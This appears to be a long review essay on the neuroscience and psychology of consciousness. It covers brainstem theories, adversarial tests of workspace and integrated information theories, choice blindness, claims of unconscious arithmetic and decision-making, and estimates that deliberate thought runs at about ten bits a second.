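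### Experience without a cortex

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007) counts any creature as conscious if it sees, hears or feels anything at all, however vaguely. In his view, it doesn't also have to know that it is seeing, an extra ability that only some big-brained species have. He argues that the basic capacity for experience depends on the upper brainstem, which is much older than the large cortex of mammals, and that the cortex mainly makes the contents of experience more elaborate.

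His argument starts with Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who removed large pieces of cortex from epileptic patients under local anaesthetic while talking to them. By 1954 they had experience of 750 such operations. Patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information, but removing the tissue never interrupted their consciousness.

Merker then suggests that the brainstem may help an animal decide what to do next. The best choice depends on what the animal needs, what is around it and how its body is positioned. A thirsty animal might head for the nearest water, unless it would have to turn its back on a predator to get there. It is efficient to consider these factors together, and the roof of the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, receives signals about all three. Merker proposes that it combines them in a simulation of a body moving through a world, and that to be conscious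 is to occupy the centre of this simulation. Feelings enter the simulation when they matter to the decision. For example, we breathe without noticing until the gases in our blood reach dangerous levels, and then we feel panic.

Merker's most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. He read more than 26,000 e-mails between their parents and carers, and in 2004 he spent a week with five of the families. In his account, which the neuropsychologist Mark Solms quotes in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the children were awake and responded to their surroundings. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* adds that such children express emotions and preferences. Mammals also continue to pursue goals after experimenters remove their cortex.

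Critics have questioned both the anatomy and the inference. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that some of the children still had a remnant of the frontal lobe, which might be enough to produce awareness. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007) grants that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but holds that experience seems to require the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing the children do requires reflective consciousness, but Merker never claimed that it did.

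The more serious difficulty is that the children cannot say what they experience, so we have to infer it from their behaviour. Penfield's seizure patients and people with blindsight show how poor a guide behaviour can be. Merker's partial answer is that massive damage to an adult's cortex also disrupts the brainstem systems that were receiving its signals, so it may do more harm than growing up without a cortex. But if so, the children show what a brainstem can do when it develops largely alone, and it may not do the same in other people.

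### Feelings and insects

Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who spent decades studying emotional systems deep in the brains of mammals, thought that consciousness began as a way of feeling how well the body's needs were being met. In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, they discuss a patient who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain. According to one theory, this part of the cortex is necessary for having a subjective self, yet the patient told an interviewer, "I am aware that you are aware that I am aware." They acknowledge that his case refutes only that theory, since he had plenty of other cortex. They rely more on evidence from animals, which keep much of their emotional behaviour after the cortex is removed.

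Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence. Merker cites studies in which stimulating a region of the midbrain called the periaqueductal grey gave conscious people powerful emotional reactions. But these people also had a cortex, so the midbrain might generate the feeling itself, or it might trigger activity elsewhere that does.

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have extended Merker's argument to insects. As *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains, they compare the midbrain with the central complex, an insect brain region that also combines several senses to model the moving animal in its surroundings. They argue that if this kind of model is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in a bee. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects the premise about vertebrates. It argues that there is strong evidence that people need a cortex for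 experience, and that experiments on the midbrain undermine Merker's case.

Even if Merker is right about vertebrates, the analogy between insects and vertebrates might be too broad, because Moravec's robots also combined sensor readings into a map and used it to steer. Barron and Klein could reply that a robot has no needs, but then they would have to show that needs, as well as spatial modelling, work similarly in insects and vertebrates.

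### Two theories put to the test

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the largest direct test of theories of consciousness so far. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts cannot account for. Its supporters expect the most important network to be towards the back of the cortex, while workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and on what would count as failure, before neutral teams collected the data.

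The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

| Prediction about | Global workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content of experience appears | Prefrontal cortex: found for the category of a picture, mostly absent for its orientation, absent for its identity | Back of the cortex: found for category and orientation |
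| How an experience lasts | Prefrontal bursts when a picture appears and disappears: only the first burst found | Continuous activity at the back: found for category, absent for orientation |
| Which areas synchronise | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly: not found with the agreed measure, found with an exploratory one | Areas at the back, continuously: only brief synchrony found |

The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. A blank screen replacing a face is an obvious change in experience, so it should have updated the workspace. Yet none of the 655 electrodes in prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, although many of them responded when the picture appeared. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of continuous synchrony, since under the theory the connections in the network help determine what we experience. This failure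 is a little easier to excuse because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction.

Ferrante and colleagues do not choose between the theories. They raise the possibility that prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what we experience, such as the fact that we are looking at a face, and leaves out details such as which way it is turned. If so, the contents of reasoning might be a sparse summary of a much richer experience. But participants could presumably have reported which way a face was turned if asked, so the detail was available to them in Block's sense.

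The test cannot decide between the views in this section. Both theories place human consciousness in the cortex, all the participants had a brainstem, and all the pictures were easy to see. The results therefore don't show whether a brainstem alone could support experience, whether experience has effects, or whether people need awareness to chain two operations. The experiment also tested where each theory places its mechanism in the brain, so supporters could keep the central idea and propose a different location. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

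### Whether a reasoning machine must be conscious

Reasoning may be a thin layer even if experience is not. Someone could agree with Moravec that deliberate reasoning is a recent trick and with Merker that experience goes back to early vertebrates. The evidence for a late, narrow stage is mostly about access, so it doesn't settle how old experience is.

For Oakley and Halligan, a machine would not need experience to reason, because experience contributes nothing to reasoning in people either. Dennett and Graziano would look at how the machine represents itself. If it had a simplified model of its own attention and used this model to describe itself as aware, it would be conscious in the only sense they think there is. But it might reason well without such a model.

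Workspace theory ties reasoning to consciousness more closely. A machine that combines operations in new ways has to make the result of one available to the others, and if it does this by broadcasting, it has something very like access consciousness. But the chaining experiment is about human brains. Pascal's calculator carries a digit from one wheel to the next without a workspace, though it can chain only the operations its maker built in. Whether a machine with a workspace would also have experience depends on whether the right organisation is enough. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective*, intend their model to apply whatever the machine is made of. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes a functionalist view on which even a language model could feel pain if it had the right states and the right rules for moving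 between them.

If Merker, Panksepp and Solms are right, skill at reasoning is the wrong sign of consciousness to look for. A program with no body to look after and no competing needs to weigh could prove theorems without experiencing anything. A much simpler robot that had to find power, avoid damage and choose between the two might be a better candidate for consciousness, even if it could not follow an argument.

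## How much thinking happens without awareness

The thin-layer view can be right only if a great deal of unconscious competence lies beneath deliberate thought. Chater can accept that, but his view would be weakened if people could work through a problem while attending to something else. If the deep-reasoning view is right, an inference with several unfamiliar steps should take deliberate effort. The volunteers' results fit that prediction, since they could not chain two operations on a digit they had not consciously seen, but a weak signal might also explain their failure.

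Psychologists have tested whether people know why they made a choice, and have also tried to get people to solve problems without knowing it.

### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people through the smell of the garments.

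In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people could not find this solution. Maier then walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint.

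Nisbett and Wilson think that people who say why they did something are usually judging what would plausibly have caused it. Language models also seem to do this when they explain their own arithmetic. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's tests, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact, and those who had not read it predicted much the same effect. The readers apparently knew no more about the passage's effect on them than outsiders did. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but say their own predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

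Split-brain patients provide a more dramatic example. To control their epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of their brains. A picture to the left of where a patient was looking then reached only the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient, P.S., whose left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right saw a snowy scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga's hypothesis, in the words of NEJM Clinician, is that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, "even for the wrong reasons". But very few patients have been suitable for such tests. Surgery had also cut off the speaking half of P.S.'s brain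 from the information it needed, so his case shows what people may say when they lack the real reason, but it doesn't show how often people with intact brains lack it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get similar explanations from healthy people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned later. They missed swaps between different-looking faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Their reasons for the swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices, and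 some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

Researchers call this choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that they have replicated it widely, including with moral decisions and consumer preferences. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people also made the reverse mistake, confidently rejecting the outcome they wanted because they had reached it through a wrong action.

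But some people who seem blind to a swap may have noticed it and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with colour photographs, in which 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps. Once told about the trick, they correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, whether or not they said anything. Most of those who never spoke up said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, so they were being polite and knew that their reasons were invented.

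The second experiment was closer to the original because it used black-and-white faces, and people in it could pick out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. They may have missed some of the other 48, or noticed them and then forgotten. It is also much easier to suspect a computer error than a photograph changing in someone's hand. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled out people being afraid to speak up. The original 13% probably understates how many people noticed, but the effect still seems real.

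Someone can be wrong about one cause of a decision and still have deliberated, so such errors do not show that choices are nonconscious. *The biological function of consciousness* lists researchers who hold that choices, problem solving and even logic are nonconscious, and it cites Nisbett and Wilson, and Johansson and colleagues, on choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which introspection might reveal. A shopper could carefully compare four pairs of stockings, and correctly report doing so, without knowing that the order in which she looked at them affected her choice. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have held off choosing the garments they saw first, as shoppers often do.

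The stockings are also a poor test of whether deliberation matters, because they were identical. If one pair had had a hole, most people would presumably have rejected it and given the right reason. These experiments do give us good grounds to distrust people's explanations of what influenced them. A better test of deliberation is to prevent it, with a deadline or a second task, and see whether people's answers get worse.

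### Sums that nobody saw

Working out 9 − 3 − 4 takes two steps, and a person has to remember the 6 in between. If people could do this without awareness, it would be a serious problem for the deep-reasoning view, and Chater would have to explain why it did not count as thought. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) claimed that they could. The researchers showed the sum to one eye while flashing changing, colourful patterns at the other. The patterns dominate what a person sees, so the sum can stay out of awareness for as long as two seconds. People then saw a number and had to say it aloud. They were slightly faster when it was the answer to the hidden sum.

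This happened for subtraction but not for addition, which is odd because addition is easier. Sklar and colleagues wondered whether the answers to the additions had faded before the number appeared, but shorter presentations did not help. They then switched to simpler sums, such as 8 + 7, and a different task, in which people judged whether a visible equation such as 9 + 6 = 15 was correct. People made mistakes on 3.2% of trials when the hidden sum had the same answer as the visible equation and 4.4% when it did not. The difference is small, and it appeared only after the design had been changed twice.

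Attempts to repeat the subtraction result have produced conflicting findings. In 2016 Andrew Karpinski and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, an effect for addition and none for subtraction. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reports that Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann asked for the data and found a mistake in how the team had calculated average response times. The corrected figures showed no effect for either operation, and Karpinski retracted the paper. The team later published a new version, *A direct replication*, which reports a weak effect for subtraction alone among 94 people. The result depends too much on the analysis to be the basis for a theory of the mind.

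Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, also re-analysed the original data. They found only weak evidence for the subtraction effect once they allowed for differences between the target numbers as well as between people. If people had worked out the hidden sum, they should also have responded faster to numbers close to the answer than to numbers further away, as people usually do after seeing a number. The data did not show this. Moors and Hesselmann call the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive, which seems fair.

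In another study from 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller made the even bolder claim that people could follow an instruction they had not consciously seen, adding two hidden digits when a hidden word told them to. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, point out that the original check for awareness was very demanding. People had to pick the pair of digits they had been shown from all possible pairs, so someone who had glimpsed one digit could still fail. Tal and Mudrik registered their methods in advance and tripled the number of trials. They found no effect in a version with better awareness checks, which kept 126 of 269 volunteers, or in one that followed the original more closely.

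Many studies of this kind share a statistical problem, which the psychologist David Shanks explains in *Regressive research*. Researchers often test everyone's awareness and then keep only the people who score no better than chance, as Sklar and colleagues did. But some of those people may have been aware and scored low by chance. If scores on the awareness test and the main task have a correlation of *r*, people who score *z* standard deviations below average on the first will score, on average, only *r* × *z* standard deviations below average on the second.

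Shanks illustrates this with an experiment in which 40 people searched for a letter in cluttered displays and became faster at displays that repeated. A later awareness test asked them where the letter had been. Fourteen people scored at or below chance, and their scores were about one standard deviation below average. Awareness scores and speed-up had a correlation of only 0.10, so we should expect these people's speed-up to be only about a tenth of a standard deviation below average, even if no learning was unconscious. Their actual speed-up was at least as large as everyone else's. In the second half of the awareness test, the same fourteen people improved by eight percentage points, so some of them had probably known more than their first scores suggested.

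Ran Hassin, who led the 2012 work on hidden sums, had argued that unconscious processes can carry out every fundamental high-level function that conscious ones can. Hesselmann and Moors replied in *Definitely maybe*, and Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a commentary with the same title, welcomed their open-mindedness as an improvement on a flat no. They have a point, since a weak signal could explain the failures with hidden sums too, whereas a mathematician who sets a problem aside has already read it in full.

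### Choosing a car while solving anagrams

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues avoided that difficulty in a 2006 study by hiding nothing. They gave people descriptions of four cars, one of which clearly had more good features than the others. Some people then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Thinking helped when each car had only four features. But when each had twelve, about 60% of the people who had solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about it. Dijksterhuis concluded that conscious thought has too little capacity for complex choices and that unconscious thought is better at weighing many things at once. If he was right, we should read about a house or a job, do something else for a while, and then go with our feelings.

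Other laboratories got mixed results, and in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published a replication with 399 people and an analysis of the earlier studies. They designed the replication to meet the conditions that supporters thought most favourable, but distraction gave no advantage. They also found that the earlier successes came mostly from small studies, which are more likely to produce large effects by chance.

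Even the original result had a simpler explanation. People may form an impression of each car as they read, and solving anagrams may leave that impression unchanged. Those who deliberated may have given too much weight to the few features they could recall, because they had to work from memory, whereas someone choosing between four cars in ordinary life can write a list.

Shanks and the psychologist Ben Newell reviewed this and other work in 2014 and concluded that researchers had often attributed decisions to unconscious processes because they had tested awareness poorly. To test it well, researchers have to ask soon enough, about the information that drives the decision, and in a way that picks up partial knowledge. One of the best-known examples is a gambling game with four decks of cards, two of which offer large wins but lose money over time. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported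 that people began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which ones were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004 and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better.

Newell and Shanks's standards are strict, and a critic can nearly always think of a more sensitive question. But someone who claims that people made a decision unconsciously should at least have asked them the obvious questions.

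### Skills that need no supervision

The evidence is much better for things people have practised. Seeing 4 + 3 seems to bring 7 to mind even when people don't need the sum. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* describes a task in which people see a pair of digits and then say whether a third digit was one of them. After 4 and 3, they take longer to reject 7 than 9, although the task doesn't involve adding. Keha, Klotsvog and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*, found that an equation such as 4 × 6 = 24 slows people down even when they only have to name its colour. The digits in these tasks were visible, but numbers people cannot see also have effects, according to *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*. People judge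 faster whether a visible number is larger than 5 if a hidden number was on the same side of 5, even when one is a word and the other a digit.

Chess is a more impressive example because a position is much more complicated than a digit. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. From memory, a master could put about 16 pieces in the right places and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner, so his advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not a better general memory. In 2009, Andrea Kiesel and colleagues presented small parts of a board in a way that players could not consciously see. Expert players were faster to judge whether a visible position contained a check when the hidden one had the same answer, even if the hidden position never appeared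 visibly in the experiment. Novices showed no such effect.

A master therefore sees a check much as other people see a face, but chess takes more than recognition. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues compared the first move players mentioned with their final choice, using a strong chess program to score both. Experts and weaker players both did better after deliberating, on easy and hard positions. The stockings experiment could not test whether deliberation improves a choice, but this study suggests that it does, even for people with excellent intuitions.

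The psychologist Wim De Neys has found that some logical answers come quickly too. He often uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The traditional account is that 10 cents comes to mind automatically and that careful people correct it. De Neys and Bence Bago tested this by asking for one answer under a tight deadline, while people also had to remember a pattern of dots, and then a second answer with no time limit. Most people got it wrong both times, but those whose second answer was right had often given the right answer the first time.

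De Neys thinks such people have practised the relevant principles so much that they no longer need to work them out. Training experiments support him, since many people who have had a short explanation of the puzzle get new versions right even when they have to hurry. They are unlikely to be recalling an old answer, because the objects and prices change. But their fast answers may still depend on conscious thought, since people read the puzzle consciously and some may deliberate briefly before the deadline. The experiments show that people can learn to apply a rule with little effort, but not that they can discover the rule unconsciously.

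### Leaving a problem alone

Henry James wrote of dropping an idea "into the deep well of unconscious cerebration" and hoping that it would come up again improved. Many people have had a similar experience with problems, but it does not tell them what happened in the meantime. One possibility is that the mind kept working on the problem unconsciously. In *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (2016), Gilhooly illustrates this with a story about a man who spends the day on a long anagram and goes home without an answer. A night worker takes over, continues the same systematic search, and telephones at seven with the solution. The other possibility is that no unconscious work happens, and a person may forget a bad approach during the break or come across something that suggests a better one.

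In *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of unconscious thinking in the size of people's pupils, which usually widen with mental effort. They gave 40 students a puzzle about three boxes. One box holds two white balls, one holds two black balls and one holds a ball of each colour. Somebody has rearranged the labels so that they are all wrong, and the aim is to find out what each box holds by taking out as few balls as possible.

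One ball is enough if it comes from the box labelled "one white and one black". If the ball is white, that box must hold two white balls, because its label is wrong. The box labelled "two black" cannot hold two black balls, and the two white balls are in the first box, so it must hold one of each. The last box then holds the two black balls.

None of the 40 students solved the puzzle in the first four minutes. They then did simple sums aloud for eight minutes and went back to the puzzle, and 11 of them solved it. During the sums, the eye pupils of these 11 stayed about the same size. Those of the other 29 gradually shrank, as did those of 42 people who did the sums without having seen the puzzle. Macchi and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the 11 kept working on the puzzle without being aware of it.

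The result is interesting but fragile. It depends on 11 people, and the difference between the groups over time was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Pupils also respond to many things besides unconscious thought, as Macchi and colleagues acknowledge. The solvers may have been more alert or interested throughout, which would keep their pupils wide and help them solve a puzzle later.

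The solvers may also have thought consciously about the boxes between sums. Macchi and colleagues argue that this would have made their arithmetic worse, and they found no significant difference. But the solvers did the fewest sums, an average of 211, compared with 229 for people who had never seen the puzzle, and a group of 11 is too small to rule out a small effect. The researchers don't report asking whether anyone had been thinking about the boxes. The students also had unlimited time when they returned to the puzzle, so they could have worked out the answer then.

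Even if something useful happened during the sums, it may not have been reasoning. Macchi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 15% of people solved the original puzzle and 60% solved a version whose wording drew attention to the labels. This suggests the main difficulty is noticing that the labels matter. A break might help people notice this, perhaps by loosening their focus on the balls, and they could then work through the steps deliberately in a few seconds. A better experiment would interrupt people at random during the sums to ask what they were thinking about, and then give them a puzzle in which every fact is obvious but the chain of steps is long.

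### Practised steps and new ones

People can carry out practised operations without awareness, or at least without deliberating, but there is little good evidence that they can work through a new multi-step inference that way. The difference is one of degree, because practice turns deliberate steps into automatic ones. A six-year-old counts on her fingers to add 4 and 3, while an adult cannot help thinking of 7. The lack of good evidence also does not show that unconscious reasoning is impossible, especially on a problem the person has already studied carefully.

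This is nearly all that defenders of the thin-layer view need. Moravec's "upwellings from the deep" could be recognition, memory and well-learned rules, with no unconscious reasoning to connect them. Chater's denial of unconscious thought also holds up fairly well, although his slogan that the brain runs on precedents, not principles, looks too strong if people can intuitively apply a rule to a puzzle with new numbers. The deep-reasoning view correctly predicted that new inferences take effort, but Moravec also expected calculation to take hard concentration. Both sides can agree that familiar operations supply the steps and that deliberate thought puts them in an order nobody has taught. They disagree about whether finding that order is a small addition or most of the achievement.

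## How much information and brain tissue deliberate thought uses

If deliberate thought is only a small addition to the mind, it might be small in a measurable way, such as handling little information or needing few neurons. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, December 2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that people think and act at about ten bits a second.

### Ten bits a second

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰), which is why a good player of Twenty Questions can usually guess what somebody is thinking of. If that person took a few seconds to think of it, they chose it at a rate of ten bits a second or less.

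The main example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Characters chosen at random from the 26 letters and a space would carry nearly five bits each, but typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key, because it makes no difference to the text.

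Blindfolded speedcubing helps check whether the typist's fingers are the bottleneck, because competitors study a Rubik's cube before solving it without seeing it. In 2023 the American speedcuber Tommy Cherry inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was almost 18 bits a second.

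The other rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits a second, for pressing the key that matches a light, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects in a brief display. Ten bits a second is a round number for this fairly wide range. It also doesn't specifically measure reasoning, since a good typist hardly deliberates about the keys. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* tries to isolate the high-level control of thought and estimates its capacity at 3 to 4 bits a second, so deliberate reasoning may be slower still.

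### A hundred million to one

The eyes take in far more information. The voltage of a cone, a retinal cell used for daylight vision, varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits a second, so six million cones could transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide by ten to get a ratio of 100 million. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that neuroscientists should give this gap much more attention.

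The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The typist's figure leaves out everything predictable, while the eye's figure is a maximum that assumes every cone receives its own unpredictable signal. In a real scene, neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light. The retina also compresses the signal, and Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second. *Vision* (2025) puts the information leaving the retina at about a megabyte a second and the amount people recognise at about 40 bits, a smaller but still enormous ratio of 200,000.

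Such a gap may not be unique to human thought. Zheng and Meister used published data on a tethered fruit fly, which tries to turn when the scene around it rotates, and calculated that its steering conveyed 0.62 bits a second. A single neuron in a fly's visual system conveys about 100 times as much about this kind of motion. The fly was steering in only one dimension, so a free fly may convey more, but a recently evolved layer of reasoning seems an unlikely explanation for the fly's low rate.

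### An outer and an inner brain

Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain" from an "inner brain". The outer brain handles the senses and muscles, with millions of signals travelling in parallel. The primary visual cortex, for instance, has about 10,000 modules, each of which analyses its own small patch of the scene. The inner brain receives only the few bits that matter for what the person is doing, and combines them with goals and memories to choose an action. The border between the two need not be sharp. In the roof of the midbrain, where Merker located his simulation of a body moving through a world, the upper layers receive detailed visual signals and the lower layers represent possible targets for action.

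The inner brain seems to do one thing at a time. We can follow one conversation at a noisy party but not all of them, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Workspace theory describes a stage like this, but Zheng and Meister ask why the brain has one. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

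Zheng and Meister suggest that thought reuses the brain's machinery for moving through space. Early animals probably used their nervous systems to steer towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can take only one path from there, so it needs to make only one such decision at a time. Human thinking might be a kind of navigation among concepts, without moving the muscles. Zheng and Meister point out that memory champions often imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the items they have to remember along the route. They also mention that parts of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, connect with the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex.

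This fits the thin-layer view very well, since reasoning would be an old skill applied to new material. But having one body doesn't explain why we can't compare several paths at once, since an animal that can take only one path could still benefit from doing so before it sets off. The champions' trick shows that people have good memories for places, but it is weak evidence that they navigate when they check a proof. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that they don't know how the brain's circuits impose the limit.

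### What the typist's body is doing

The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what a body does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had not counted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

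*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why the method misses these signals. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times a second. Meanwhile, their fingers move into position, steady the cube and correct their grip by touch. These adjustments are fast and precise, but they count towards the rate only if they change which move the person makes.

It is hard to say how much faster the uncounted work is. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a stake in the question, has published a rough calculation for posture. With 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each and 10 samples a second, the rate is 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. Ten positions per joint is very coarse, and a finer description would need more bits. But treating each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier inflates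 the result.

An older experiment deals with that problem better. In *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements*, Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues (2013) had a ballerina perform a sequence and repeat it as exactly as she could. They counted only the movement that recurred in the repetition, since that was the part she controlled. They also excluded whatever they could predict from each movement's direction and speed, and corrected for body parts that move together, such as the knee and the calf. One segment measured about 160 bits a second, compared with 3.7 to 4.9 for pointing with a computer mouse.

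That number comes from a single segment of one dance and changes considerably with the details of the analysis. The ballerina already knew the steps, so she was not *choosing* 160 bits of movement every second. Still, the number suggests that a body can carry out precise movements many times faster than a person chooses them. Neither figure measures balance, so "vastly" remains a reasonable guess.

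If Sauerbrei is right, the contrast between conscious and unconscious work is larger than Zheng and Meister's headline implies. Deliberate choice would still proceed at about ten bits a second, while unconscious competence would produce output quickly as well as process input quickly. The few bits we choose are also useful only because of the unconscious work they trigger. Jiang similarly argues that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speaker and listener already share so much knowledge.

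### Few bits, many neurons

None of this shows that deliberate thought needs little machinery, because a small output can take a lot of computation to produce. Mathematicians can spend centuries on whether a conjecture is true, though the answer is only one bit. Deep Blue could examine 200 million chess positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If it then chose one of 32 legal moves, its output was five bits.

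Zheng and Meister are puzzled by how many neurons the inner brain has. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second, as much as the whole person. A realistic simulation of a simple perceptual decision needs only 2,000 neurons. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had 650,000 artificial neurons and sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, which means extracting about ten bits from each. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which scientists often associate with planning and control, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

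They doubt that the extra neurons average out noise or serve as spares, because single neurons can be very precise and a small stroke can destroy part of a person's vision. Meister told The Transmitter that there is "no useful theory" of why the prefrontal cortex needs a billion neurons.

He and Zheng tentatively suggest that the brain may need a lot of circuitry to keep changing which ten bits from the senses get through. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and a driver keeps switching between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard. Each subtask or glance needs a different ten bits. Most experiments would miss this switching because the animal makes the same simple choice repeatedly.

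A defender of the deep-reasoning view could offer another explanation. The simulation and AlexNet choose among options fixed in advance, whereas reasoning has to combine people and roles in new ways, which LISA's designers found hard to model. But neither explanation includes an estimate of how many neurons the job would take.

### Where the neurons are

Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* gives estimates of 16 to 26 billion neurons for the cortex, or nearly 20% of the total, although the cortex makes up about 80% of the brain's mass. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons according to a widely used count published in 2009 by Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

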